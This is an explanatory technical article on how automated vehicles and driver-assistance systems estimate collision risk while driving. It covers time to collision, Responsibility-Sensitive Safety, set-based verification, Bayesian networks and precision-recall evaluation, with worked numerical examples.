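# Estimating collision risk while driving with rules, Bayesian networks, decision trees and neural networks

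## What does a runtime collision-risk model take in and give out?

A runtime collision-risk model is software that estimates, during a drive, how likely the current traffic situation is to end in a crash. Automated vehicles use the estimate to choose how to drive, and driver-assistance systems use it to time a warning or an emergency stop. The model takes in situation features, which are measurable properties of the scene such as the gap to the car ahead, the speeds of both cars, rain or a nearby pedestrian crossing. It outputs a level of risk for the ego vehicle, the one that carries the model. That level may be a probability, a score, a class such as "low" or "high", or a time in seconds.

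Methods for grading danger without waiting for crashes are older than automated driving. General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts in 1968, according to the review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021). In 1972 Hayward introduced time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present velocity. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as the most used metric for this purpose. TTC is a surrogate safety measure, a proxy for crash risk that researchers can compute from ordinary traffic.

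### Why estimate risk during the drive?

Manufacturers already analyse risk before a vehicle goes on sale. Under ISO 26262, the industry's voluntary standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible accident, by exposure (how probable the hazardous driving situation is) and by controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm). *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes a car leaving a motorway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on. Because its forward radar is limited, the system may fail to slow the car safely, and the car may hit the one ahead. The crash would be severe, but the situation is uncommon and the standard's tables treat it as easy to control, so the combined rating drops to a level that does not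 count as safety-critical. The hazard's final rating could still be higher, because the standard rates a hazard by its worst operating scenario, and some other road may be worse than the ramp.

Such a rating applies whenever the vehicle is on the road, even when conditions are nowhere near the worst case. Dynamic risk assessment instead estimates risk from the present situation. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) expect this to have two benefits. A vehicle could keep operating with a fault that poses little risk in its current situation. For example, a weak side radar matters very little on an empty straight road, although it matters a good deal during a lane change on a full motorway. The vehicle could also lower the risk by changing the situation, for instance by slowing down. Reich and Trapp, who proposed the SINADRA framework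 for dynamic risk assessment, likewise aim to balance residual risk against driving performance, especially in situations short of the worst case.

At design time, exposure is an estimate of how often cars meet tight ramps. During the drive, it is whether the car is on such a ramp, which the system can usually determine from map and sensor data.

A design that relaxes its margins in benign conditions depends on recognising those conditions correctly, whereas worst-case margins stay in place even when the sensors misjudge the scene. Schneider and colleagues therefore treat runtime assessment as an additional layer and keep simpler, conventionally engineered mechanisms underneath it as the final safeguard.

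### Likelihood, severity and controllability

The word "risk" covers more than one quantity. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) describes it as the likelihood and severity of the damage that a vehicle may suffer in the future. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining risk as expected severity, which is the sum of each possible collision's severity multiplied by its probability (or an integral, where the possibilities are continuous).

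Weighting likelihood by severity can change which manoeuvre ranks as riskier. Suppose one manoeuvre carries a 2% chance of a bump at 10 km/h and another a 1% chance of an impact at 60 km/h. The first is riskier by likelihood alone. But if severity grows with kinetic energy, and so with the square of the speed, the faster impact is 36 times as severe and the second manoeuvre carries 18 times the risk of the first. Positions and headings are enough to determine whether two vehicles touch, but estimating severity also requires knowing their speeds and which parts meet. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore divide each vehicle into sections such as front, centre and rear, and assign a severity function to every pair of sections that could collide.

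Collision risk is the likelihood of a collision within a stated time, weighted by severity in models that include it. Many models leave severity out. For example, *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines its ideal target as the probability of a collision in the near future, given what the vehicle currently observes.

Controllability is the most difficult of the three factors to handle. For a human driver, it depends on the person, the warning display and the level of automation, and Van Eikema Hommes points out that measuring it properly takes extensive testing. For an automated vehicle, it depends largely on what the brakes, tyres and steering can still do. One runtime indicator is the time to react, which Lefèvre and colleagues describe as the time left until braking, steering or accelerating can no longer prevent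 the collision. If a model's prediction already includes evasive braking, its collision likelihood already accounts for controllability, and a separate controllability factor would count it twice.

### Three tasks, worked through on one example

According to Schneider and colleagues, every runtime model involves three tasks: choosing the features to observe, projecting them into the future under a set of assumptions, and rating the projected situation. Engineers have to settle all three at design time, even though the computation happens on the road.

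Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the model's only input features are the gap and the two speeds. Rain, brake lights and a zebra crossing ahead then cannot affect the result. Westhofen and colleagues note that any runtime monitor is also limited to what the vehicle can perceive.

For the projection, assume that the lead car keeps its speed. Three common measures follow:

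- TTC = gap ÷ (ego speed − lead speed) = 20 ÷ (15 − 10) = 4 s
- Time headway = gap ÷ ego speed = 20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.33 s
- Required deceleration = (ego speed − lead speed)² ÷ (2 × gap) = 5² ÷ (2 × 20) = 0.625 m/s²

Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the lead car is now. Required deceleration is the constant braking that just avoids contact. If the ego vehicle brakes at a rate *a*, it loses its 5 m/s of excess speed in 5/*a* seconds. It closes in at 2.5 m/s on average during that time, so the gap shrinks by 12.5/*a* metres. Setting this equal to the 20 m gap gives 0.625 m/s², which is gentle braking that lasts 8 seconds.

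Definitions vary between publications. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) omits the factor of 2 from the required deceleration, which would give 1.25 m/s² for the same two cars. A threshold chosen for one formula is therefore wrong for the other.

The measures also track different dangers. If the lead car speeds up to 15 m/s, the gap stops shrinking, so TTC becomes infinite and the required deceleration falls to zero. The time headway is still 1.33 s, and it is the measure that matters if the lead driver then brakes hard.

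The results depend heavily on the assumption about the lead car. If the lead car brakes at 2 m/s² until it stops and the ego vehicle holds its speed, they now collide after about 2.6 s. To stop behind the lead car, the ego vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s² from this moment on, four times the earlier figure, although all three features are unchanged.

Both calculations use deterministic assumptions, meaning that each follows a single future and treats it as certain. A probabilistic assumption assigns probabilities to several futures. Suppose the lead car keeps its speed with probability 0.9 and brakes as described with probability 0.1 (invented figures). If the ego vehicle does nothing, the probability of contact within 3 s is then 0.1, compared with zero under the constant-speed assumption. Following one future takes little computation, but Lefèvre and colleagues consider such predictions unreliable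 beyond about a second because they ignore errors in the measured state and the shortcomings of the motion model.

The last step is to rate the result. The simplest rating compares a number with a threshold, for example "TTC below 3 s is critical". Westhofen and colleagues point out that suitable thresholds differ between human and automated drivers. A finer rating keeps the number itself. How fine the rating must be depends on its use. Li and colleagues argue that a warning system only needs to rank more dangerous moments above less dangerous ones, which is less demanding than giving a correct probability for each.

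### Where the estimate goes

Schneider and colleagues identify three places in an automated vehicle where the risk estimate can be used. It can constrain the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, which is the use Tolksdorf and colleagues have in mind. Their calculation assigns some risk to a near miss because the positions of other road users are uncertain, so a planner that limits risk will keep a greater distance when the uncertainty is larger or the possible crash is more severe. The estimate also has to be fast, because a planner compares many candidate movements in a fraction of a second. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore consider the amount of computation random sampling requires a disadvantage.

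The vehicle can also use the estimate to check whether a trajectory from the planner is safe. If the trajectory fails the check, the vehicle needs an alternative, such as a manoeuvre that brings it to a lower-risk state.

In the remaining role, a monitor tracks the general level of risk, which isn't directly tied to any trajectory, and adjusts safety parameters that would otherwise stay fixed. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a minimum-distance rule whose settings are chosen during development. Human drivers break the rule quite often in ordinary traffic, and a car that obeys it rigidly can be overcautious, so a monitor could adapt the settings to the conditions. *DEV* (2025) describes a related scheme that uses the risk estimate to switch individual automation features on or off, which shifts work between the driver and the vehicle.

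In a human-driven car, the risk estimate may go straight to a warning system or to the emergency brake. Lefèvre and colleagues explain that an emergency-braking system can compare the time to collision (TTC) with the time the car needs to stop, while a warning system must add the driver's reaction time to that stopping time.

### Five classes of model

The model uses a formal representation of how the risk level depends on the features. Schneider and colleagues sort the possible representations into five classes, and the table gives examples of each.

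| Class | How it connects features with risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Equations state how each quantity depends on its causes | Structural equations that link rain to tyre grip, grip to stopping distance, and stopping distance to risk |
| Rule-based | Boolean rules combine conditions that are true or false | "Gap below 20 m and wet road: high risk" |
| Generative | A model of how situations and observations arise together, from which risk follows by Bayes' rule | A hidden Markov model of how drivers approach a red light |
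| Discriminative | A model fitted to predict the risk label directly from the features | A support vector machine that separates dangerous from normal approaches |
| Deep learning | A neural network with several layers learns the mapping, often from raw or lightly processed data | A network that turns vehicle motion and road context into a risk score |

A label is the risk value or class given as the correct answer for a training example. The two middle classes of learned model are easiest to tell apart on a shared problem. Lefèvre and colleagues report on work that used tens of thousands of trajectories recorded at one road intersection, including enough traffic-light violations to learn what a violation looks like. Two solutions worked on this data. One used hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of observations as the product of unobserved states that follow one another with certain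 probabilities. It had one model for law-abiding drivers and one for violators, and derived the danger signal by comparing how well each fit the approach of a new car. The other solution combined a filter over time with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary between two groups of examples without describing how either group drives.

In symbols, a discriminative classifier models p(risk | features) directly. A generative one models p(features | risk) and p(risk), and then applies Bayes' rule:

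p(risk | features) = p(features | risk) × p(risk) ÷ p(features)

The five classes overlap. "Deep learning" describes the type of model, while "generative" and "discriminative" describe which probability it models, so a neural network can be either. Most networks that classify scenes are discriminative. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) used neural networks as generative classifiers for images and text, and found that they coped better than discriminative ones when the test data differed from the training data. The experiments included no traffic task, so they don't show whether that advantage carries over to driving risk. *Deriving discriminative classifiers from generative models* (2022) shows that some classifiers usually considered generative can also be computed in a discriminative way, which suggests that the label describes how a classifier is constructed rather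 than the finished classifier.

"Generative" has a second meaning. In deep learning, it often means only that a model can produce realistic new samples, according to *Generative vs. Discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification* (2024). A program that creates plausible traffic scenes is generative in this sense but may not estimate risk.

Other classes of model overlap just as much. TTC comes from physics, but TTC with a threshold is a Boolean rule. A fitted decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules whose thresholds come from data instead of an expert. However, a model's class does limit the assumptions it can express. Lefèvre and colleagues regard the inability to account for uncertainty as an established limitation of rule-based systems, whereas generative models represent uncertainty with probabilities.

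### Precision and recall

Tests of these models usually measure how well the output separates dangerous situations from ordinary ones, summarised by precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified. Recall, which Westhofen and colleagues call sensitivity, is the share of dangerous situations that set off an alarm.

If 10 of 1,000 recorded situations are dangerous and a model raises 20 alarms, 8 of them correct, its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. It also raises no alarm in 978 of the 990 harmless situations, or nearly 99%. That figure is high even though most of the alarms are false, which is why precision matters so much when danger is rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the same case against the more familiar ROC curve, which plots recall against the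 share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm.

Most models output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. With a lower threshold, the model above might raise 100 alarms and catch all 10 dangerous situations, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. *Resolving power* (2023) describes the area under this curve as the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of dangerous situations in the data, here 0.01. Areas are therefore not comparable between data sets with different shares of dangerous situations. An area of 0.4 would be a strong result on these recordings but a poor one on a set in which half the situations are dangerous.

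McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better than the area under the ROC curve for rare events, and that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more frequent. In driving data, that could mean rewarding progress at busy junctions over progress on quiet roads. *Resolving power* adds that the precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and positives are scarce, as is normal in crash data. The area also depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Halving every probability would leave the area unchanged.

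## How do physics formulas and fixed rules rate risk?

The simplest risk models use the laws of motion to compute a quantity, such as time to collision (TTC), and compare it with a limit. For example, a Boolean rule can classify a TTC below 3 s as critical. Engineers can join such rules with "and" or "or", so a car might warn the driver if TTC is below 3 s or the required deceleration is above 3 m/s².

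The choice of TTC limit can change whether a situation counts as a conflict. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, list limits of 1.5, 2 and 3 s that researchers have used to identify traffic conflicts, and use 5 s themselves to miss as few as possible. If an ego vehicle closes at 5 m/s on a car 20 m ahead, its TTC is 4 s, which counts as a conflict only under the 5 s limit. A Boolean rule also ignores how far the TTC is below the limit, so with a 3 s limit, a TTC of 2.9 s and a TTC of 0.5 s produce the same warning.

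### What each formula assumes about motion

TTC and required deceleration both assume that the car ahead keeps its speed. Modified TTC assumes constant acceleration instead, so it can account for a car ahead that is already braking.

In their usual form, all of these treat traffic as a single line of vehicles, so they miss a car that drifts sideways from the next lane. Two-dimensional TTC adds a second calculation for movement across the road:

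- TTC along the road = (distance between the front ends − length of the car ahead) ÷ closing speed along the road
- TTC across the road = (distance between the centre lines − car width) ÷ closing speed across the road

Each result counts only if the cars would also overlap in the other direction at that moment. Otherwise it is set to infinity. The two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the two results. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, drive side by side at the same speed with their centre lines 3.5 m apart, and one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s. Ordinary TTC is infinite because neither car is catching up with the other, but two-dimensional TTC is (3.5 − 1.8) ÷ 0.5 = 3.4 s.

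This version still assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is a poor assumption on a roundabout or for a lorry whose trailer is at an angle to its cab. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, corrected for differences in heading and treated the tractor and trailer as separate bodies. They simulated 30 cut-ins by a tractor with a semitrailer. Their measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipe collisions, against 7 for the existing formula, and did about as well as existing measures on rear-end collisions. The test is small, but the geometry would lead one to expect the existing formula to miss sideswipes.

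### Measuring how hard a collision is to avoid

A collision can be easy to avoid even when TTC is short. Cheng and colleagues describe two cars merging at an intersection, one of which had already slowed almost enough to resolve the conflict. Two-dimensional TTC fell to 1.64 s, its lowest value in the encounter, then jumped to infinity once the predicted paths no longer touched. By then, a relative acceleration of only 0.07 m/s² would have kept the cars apart.

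That last figure is their proposed measure, evasive acceleration. To compute it, the model predicts where both road users will go if neither reacts, and calculates the path of one relative to the other. It then adds a constant acceleration **a**, in any direction, which shifts the relative position by ½**a***t*² after *t* seconds. Evasive acceleration is the smallest magnitude of **a** that keeps the two outlines from overlapping throughout the period considered. The result is the same whichever road user accelerates.

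To predict the paths road users would take if nobody reacted, Cheng and colleagues assume that each one keeps a constant speed and either continues in a straight line or keeps turning at its present rate. They average the results of the four possible combinations. The calculation takes about 5 ms per moment of traffic.

In the example of the car 20 m ahead, evasive acceleration is lower than required deceleration. Braking alone would take 0.625 m/s², but the ego vehicle could also move sideways by one car width, 1.8 m, in the 4 s before contact, which takes only 0.225 m/s². Evasive acceleration is therefore at most 0.225 m/s², whether or not there is a free lane to move into. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, noting that the measure covers only two road users at a time, weights all directions equally and leaves out severity.

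They tested it on 44,180 encounters that did not end in a crash, from five sets of recorded traffic in Germany, China and the United States, and on 658 reconstructed crashes. For each measure, they set the alarm threshold so that a fixed share of the harmless encounters would trigger it. They then replayed the crashes and noted how long before impact the alarm came on and stayed on.

| Measure | Median warning, 10% of harmless encounters trigger an alarm | Median warning, 1% trigger an alarm |
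|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

In the last column, the extra 0.6 s compared with two-dimensional TTC is useful for an emergency brake, but the total of 1.2 s gives a human driver little time to react.

Evasive acceleration was also the best measure for telling crashes from harmless encounters. For moments between 1.5 and 0.1 s before impact, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.901, compared with 0.812 for the next-best measure. Each crash supplied up to 15 moments and each harmless encounter only one, so up to 18% of the samples were dangerous. Dangerous moments make up a far smaller share of real driving, so precision would be far lower on the road.

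The choice of harmless encounters probably also favours the new measure, evasive acceleration. An encounter was included only if TTC or one of its two-dimensional variants had dropped to 5 s or less, so the set contains many cases in which TTC indicates danger but no collision follows. Evasive acceleration may well still perform better in a sample chosen another way, but the size of its advantage could change.

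### Adding causes with structural equations

None of these formulas includes the weather or the state of the road. A structural equation model can add such factors through a chain of equations. A small model of stopping on a wet road could look like this, with invented values for grip:

- grip = 0.8 on a dry road, 0.5 on a wet one
- available braking = grip × 9.81 m/s²
- stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × available braking)

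At 20 m/s with a reaction time of 1 s, the car needs 45.5 m to stop on the dry road and 60.8 m on the wet one. With an obstacle 50 m ahead, rain alone makes a safe situation dangerous. The model can also predict the effect of slowing down. At 15 m/s on the wet road, the stopping distance is 37.9 m.

Drivers tend to slow down in rain, so crash records can make rain look less dangerous than it is at a given speed. The separate equations in a structural model help with this problem because an engineer can set the speed directly without changing the link between rain and grip.

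The drawback is that someone has to write down every link correctly. In *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, Iberraken and Adouane (2023) count modelling errors and simplifications among the main reasons model-based systems are hard to validate.

### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The formulas so far predict what will happen if other road users carry on much as they are. A more cautious rule is to check whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a crash if the car in front suddenly braked hard. This is the basis of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

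To show by test driving that an automated car causes no more than one fatality in a billion hours, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. RSS was designed to avoid this by turning common-sense principles, such as not hitting someone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas with provable consequences.

For two cars in the same lane, the formula follows from a worst-case story. The front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car takes some time to respond, and during that time it may even be speeding up. It then brakes, at a rate that it can be relied on to achieve. The rear car's speed is *v*ᵣ, the front car's speed is *v*f and the response time is ρ. The minimum distance has four terms:

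1. During the response time, the rear car covers *v*ᵣρ at its present speed.
2. If it accelerates at *a* during that time, it covers a further ½*a*ρ².
3. It is now travelling at *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ. Braking at a rate *b*ᵣ, it needs (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² ÷ (2*b*ᵣ) to stop.
4. The front car also moves on while it brakes. At its hardest braking *b*f, it covers *v*f² ÷ (2*b*f), which is subtracted.

If the sum is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response and hardest braking of 8 m/s² for the front car. The result then depends on how well the rear car brakes:

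| Term | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at present speed during the response | 20 m | 20 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 1 m | 1 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 22 m/s | 60.5 m | 30.25 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −25 m | −25 m |
| **Minimum distance** | **56.5 m** | **26.25 m** |

RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. A car alongside in the next lane is therefore not dangerous if it is far enough to the side.

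When the gap in a lane becomes too short, the rear car must make the "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than the assumed amount during the response time, and must then brake at the assumed rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest, which keeps the amount of computation small.

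### What the RSS proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always gives the proper response will never rear-end the car in front, as long as the front car does not brake harder than assumed or reverse. Their proof, by induction, starts with the rear car at a safe gap. Any crash must come after the gap becomes too short, and giving the proper response from that moment prevents the crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a computer-checked proof for movement along the road.

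RSS aims only to ensure that the ego vehicle does not cause a crash, so it does not guarantee that others won't hit that vehicle. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. If every road user kept to RSS's assumptions and responded properly, there would be no crashes.

The formula also has a gap, because its proof takes for granted that the rear car's assumed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. The formula still holds when the two are equal, as in the 26.25 m case. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that RSS does not cover an ego vehicle that can brake harder than the vehicle ahead, such as a car behind a heavy lorry.

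Suppose the front vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives a gap of 1.25 m, but the vehicles need 7.5 m, because the gap shrinks by 3 m during the response time and by another 4.5 m before the rear car has slowed to the front vehicle's speed. The formula is wrong here because it compares only where the two vehicles stop, and they would collide while both are still moving.

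### Checking every legal movement

RSS uses a separate formula for each type of encounter. Set-based online verification, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), instead computes everywhere that other road users could be. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) describes software that does this for the next three to six seconds, covering all movements that traffic law permits. To run fast enough, the software uses simplified models of cars and pedestrians. The modeled road users can move more freely than real ones, so the computed area always includes the positions a real road user could reach.

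In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff describe how to check a planned path before the vehicle follows it. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. The verifier finds the last point on that path from which the vehicle can still avoid every area that others might legally occupy. From there it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, by braking or swerving into another lane, that ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The vehicle may follow the proposed path only if this manoeuvre exists. If the next proposal fails the check, the vehicle continues along the last approved path and, if necessary, performs its fail-safe manoeuvre.

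The area a road user could reach grows quickly with time. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction may be anywhere within 6 m of the starting point after 3 s. Requiring a clear path for the whole journey would rule out most plans, so this verifier approves a short stretch at a time and keeps an escape manoeuvre available.

Because the vehicle starts from a standstill and always has an approved manoeuvre to fall back on, Pek and Althoff can prove that it will not cause a collision. The proof depends on these conditions:

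- Other road users move legally and within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration.
- The sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view, and the stated measurement errors are large enough.
- The vehicle follows the planned path, or the calculation includes a sufficient margin for its deviations.

In their experiments, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, about 7 km/h, but a running child is faster than that. They criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee also depends on how others behave. Their prediction can, however, adjust for a road user who is seen breaking the law.

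A BMW stayed safe in all 127 test drives. In one drive, the researchers replaced the normal planner with one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the verifier still stopped the car before it reached a foam dummy. In the experiments they describe, the dangerous road users were dummies or existed only in software, so the drives tested planning much more than perception.

### Are worst-case rules too strict for ordinary traffic?

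According to Schneider and colleagues, human drivers often break RSS, the minimum-distance rule, and the overcautious driving it can cause may even reduce safety. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how closely drivers keep to a safety-distance rule, using 14.3 million data points from traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Just over half of the drivers obeyed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. The overall score was 0.867, where 1 means full compliance. Some of the worst scores came from errors in the data, such as vehicles that appeared to overlap.

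Pek and Althoff found far fewer problems when they applied their verifier to human driving. A driver covered a 17 km route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic, and the researchers checked the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier would have intervened at 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). The researchers judged 47 of these interventions justified, 26 because the driver was following too closely. Most of the 54 unjustified ones arose because the software lacked the right-of-way rules.

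The two results are hard to compare directly because the verifier also accepts a short gap if the car could swerve. It assumed a reaction time of only 0.3 s, which makes shorter gaps acceptable. How often people "violate" a safe distance depends heavily on the values used in the formula.

Nobody has fixed those numbers for RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which documents an RSS software library, leaves them adjustable for the same reason. More cautious values require longer gaps. If the front car could brake infinitely hard, the subtracted term would vanish and the 56.5 m in the example would become 81.5 m, as if every car ahead were already standing still. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) picks values to match a German rule of thumb that the safe distance in metres is half the speed in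 km/h. At 100 km/h, its values give about 48 m.

Researchers usually answer this objection by adapting the parameters to the situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already allow different values for wet or icy roads, and Schneider and colleagues propose adjusting the values using the risk estimated while driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts the movements of road users, infers limits on acceleration and braking from the recent movements of nearby vehicles. This makes the limits more realistic on average, but a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still brake hard a moment later.

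*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that people would be unlikely to want a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. It supports using probabilities to choose how cautiously to drive in current conditions, but warns that probabilistic analysis could cancel much of the benefit of having a proof.

The worked example shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose the ego vehicle classifies the road as dry, is set to assume it can brake at 8 m/s², and follows at 26.25 m. If the road under its wheels is slippery and it can brake at only 4 m/s², while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the front car at about 56 km/h after that car has stopped. The proof remains valid, but one of its assumptions was false, and whether such assumptions hold now depends on the model that estimates the road conditions.

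## How does a Bayesian network combine clues about a situation?

A safety rule needs a definite answer to a question like "is the road slippery?", but a car often has only clues, such as rain, a low temperature or slight wheel slip. A Bayesian network, a type of generative model, combines these clues into a probability that the road is slippery. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) traces the method to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who proposed it in 1985 as a model of how people merge information from several sources.

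### Nodes, arrows and tables

A network has one node for each variable, and each variable has a list of possible values. An arrow from rain to grip means grip depends directly on rain, which makes rain a "parent" of grip. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probabilities of the node's values for each combination of its parents' values.

The probability of any complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

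p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is the factorised joint distribution. Suppose an ego vehicle approaches a pedestrian on the pavement. A small network for this case has four nodes: place (near a crossing or elsewhere), intention (to cross or not), the report of a detector that judges whether the person is facing the road, and collision. Arrows run from place to intention, from intention to report and from intention to collision, so:

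p(place, intention, report, collision) = p(place) × p(intention | place) × p(report | intention) × p(collision | intention)

The tables could look like this. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that everyone who intends to cross does so.

| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Person intends to cross | Near a crossing | 0.30 |
| Person intends to cross | Elsewhere | 0.05 |
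| Detector reports "facing the road" | Person intends to cross | 0.8 |
| Detector reports "facing the road" | Person does not | 0.2 |
| Collision | Person crosses | 0.10 |
| Collision | Person does not | 0.001 |

Now the detector reports "facing the road". Of 1,000 pedestrians near a crossing, 300 intend to cross, and the detector gives this report for 240 of them. It also gives it for 140 of the 700 who don't intend to cross. The probability of an intention to cross is therefore 240 ÷ 380, or 0.63. Of 1,000 pedestrians away from a crossing, 50 intend to cross. The detector gives the same report for 40 of them and for 190 of the other 950, so the probability is 40 ÷ 230, or 0.17.

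The collision risk is the average of the two collision probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is. Near a crossing, it is 0.63 × 0.10 + 0.37 × 0.001 = 0.064. Elsewhere, it is 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.001 = 0.018.

| Place | Risk before any report | After "facing the road" | After "not facing the road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a crossing | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| Elsewhere | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

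A Boolean rule such as "if a pedestrian is facing the road, the risk is high" would give the same result near a crossing as elsewhere. In the network, the same report leads to a risk three and a half times as high near a crossing. A pedestrian facing away near a crossing still has a higher risk than one elsewhere about whom the car has no report.

### Adding a second clue

Odds make it easier to see how clues combine. Near a crossing, the odds that a person intends to cross are 3 to 7. The report is four times as likely from someone who intends to cross (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.63. If a second detector with the same error rates reports that the person is stepping towards the kerb, the odds are multiplied by four again, to 48 to 7, or a probability of 0.87.

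That last step is correct only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same blurred camera image, the second report may add almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to 0.63. The network would then count one clue twice, and the car would brake for people who are standing still. Adding an arrow between the two reports would correct this but would require a larger table.

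A network can also do without an input. Suppose the map is unavailable, and 20% of the pedestrians whom the car passes are near a crossing. The chance of an intention to cross is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 before the report and 0.31 after it, for a risk of 0.031. This lies between the results for the two places, as one would hope. A rule that begins "if near a crossing" has no such middle course. (A detector that gives its own degree of doubt is a further complication, which belongs with perception uncertainty.)

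Engineers can use sensitivity analysis to find out which table entries matter most. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe it as varying each entry over a plausible range and observing the effect on the output. In the pedestrian network, doubling the collision probability for people who don't cross, from 0.001 to 0.002, leaves the risk near a crossing at 0.064, while doubling it for people who do cross nearly doubles the risk, to 0.127. Measuring the probability for people who don't cross more precisely would therefore do little to improve the risk estimate.

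### Why the tables have to stay small

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs a table with 8 rows. With 10 parents it needs 1,024 rows, and with 20 it needs more than a million. Someone has to supply a probability for each row, and most describe combinations that rarely occur.

A Bayesian network with fewer arrows needs fewer probabilities. A full description of 20 yes-or-no variables, with no assumptions about independence, takes 1,048,575 probabilities, but 160 are enough if no variable has more than three parents. However, each missing arrow is an assumption. The pedestrian network has no arrow from place to collision, so a person who steps out is treated as equally likely to be hit near a crossing and elsewhere. That is doubtful, because cars often slow down near crossings.

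A wrong independence assumption can make a model dangerously underestimate risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that this could happen if rain and road friction are treated as independent, because a car's sensors tend to detect obstacles late in the same conditions that make the car take longer to stop. Suppose it rains 10% of the time (again with invented numbers). In rain, the chance of late detection is 0.5 and the chance of a slippery road is 0.6. In dry weather, both are 0.02. Averaged over all weather, late detection has a probability of 0.068 and a slippery road 0.078. If the two were independent, the probability of both at once would be the product, 0.005. The true figure is 0.030, nearly six times as high. A network with arrows from rain to both variables gives the correct probability and needs only five numbers.

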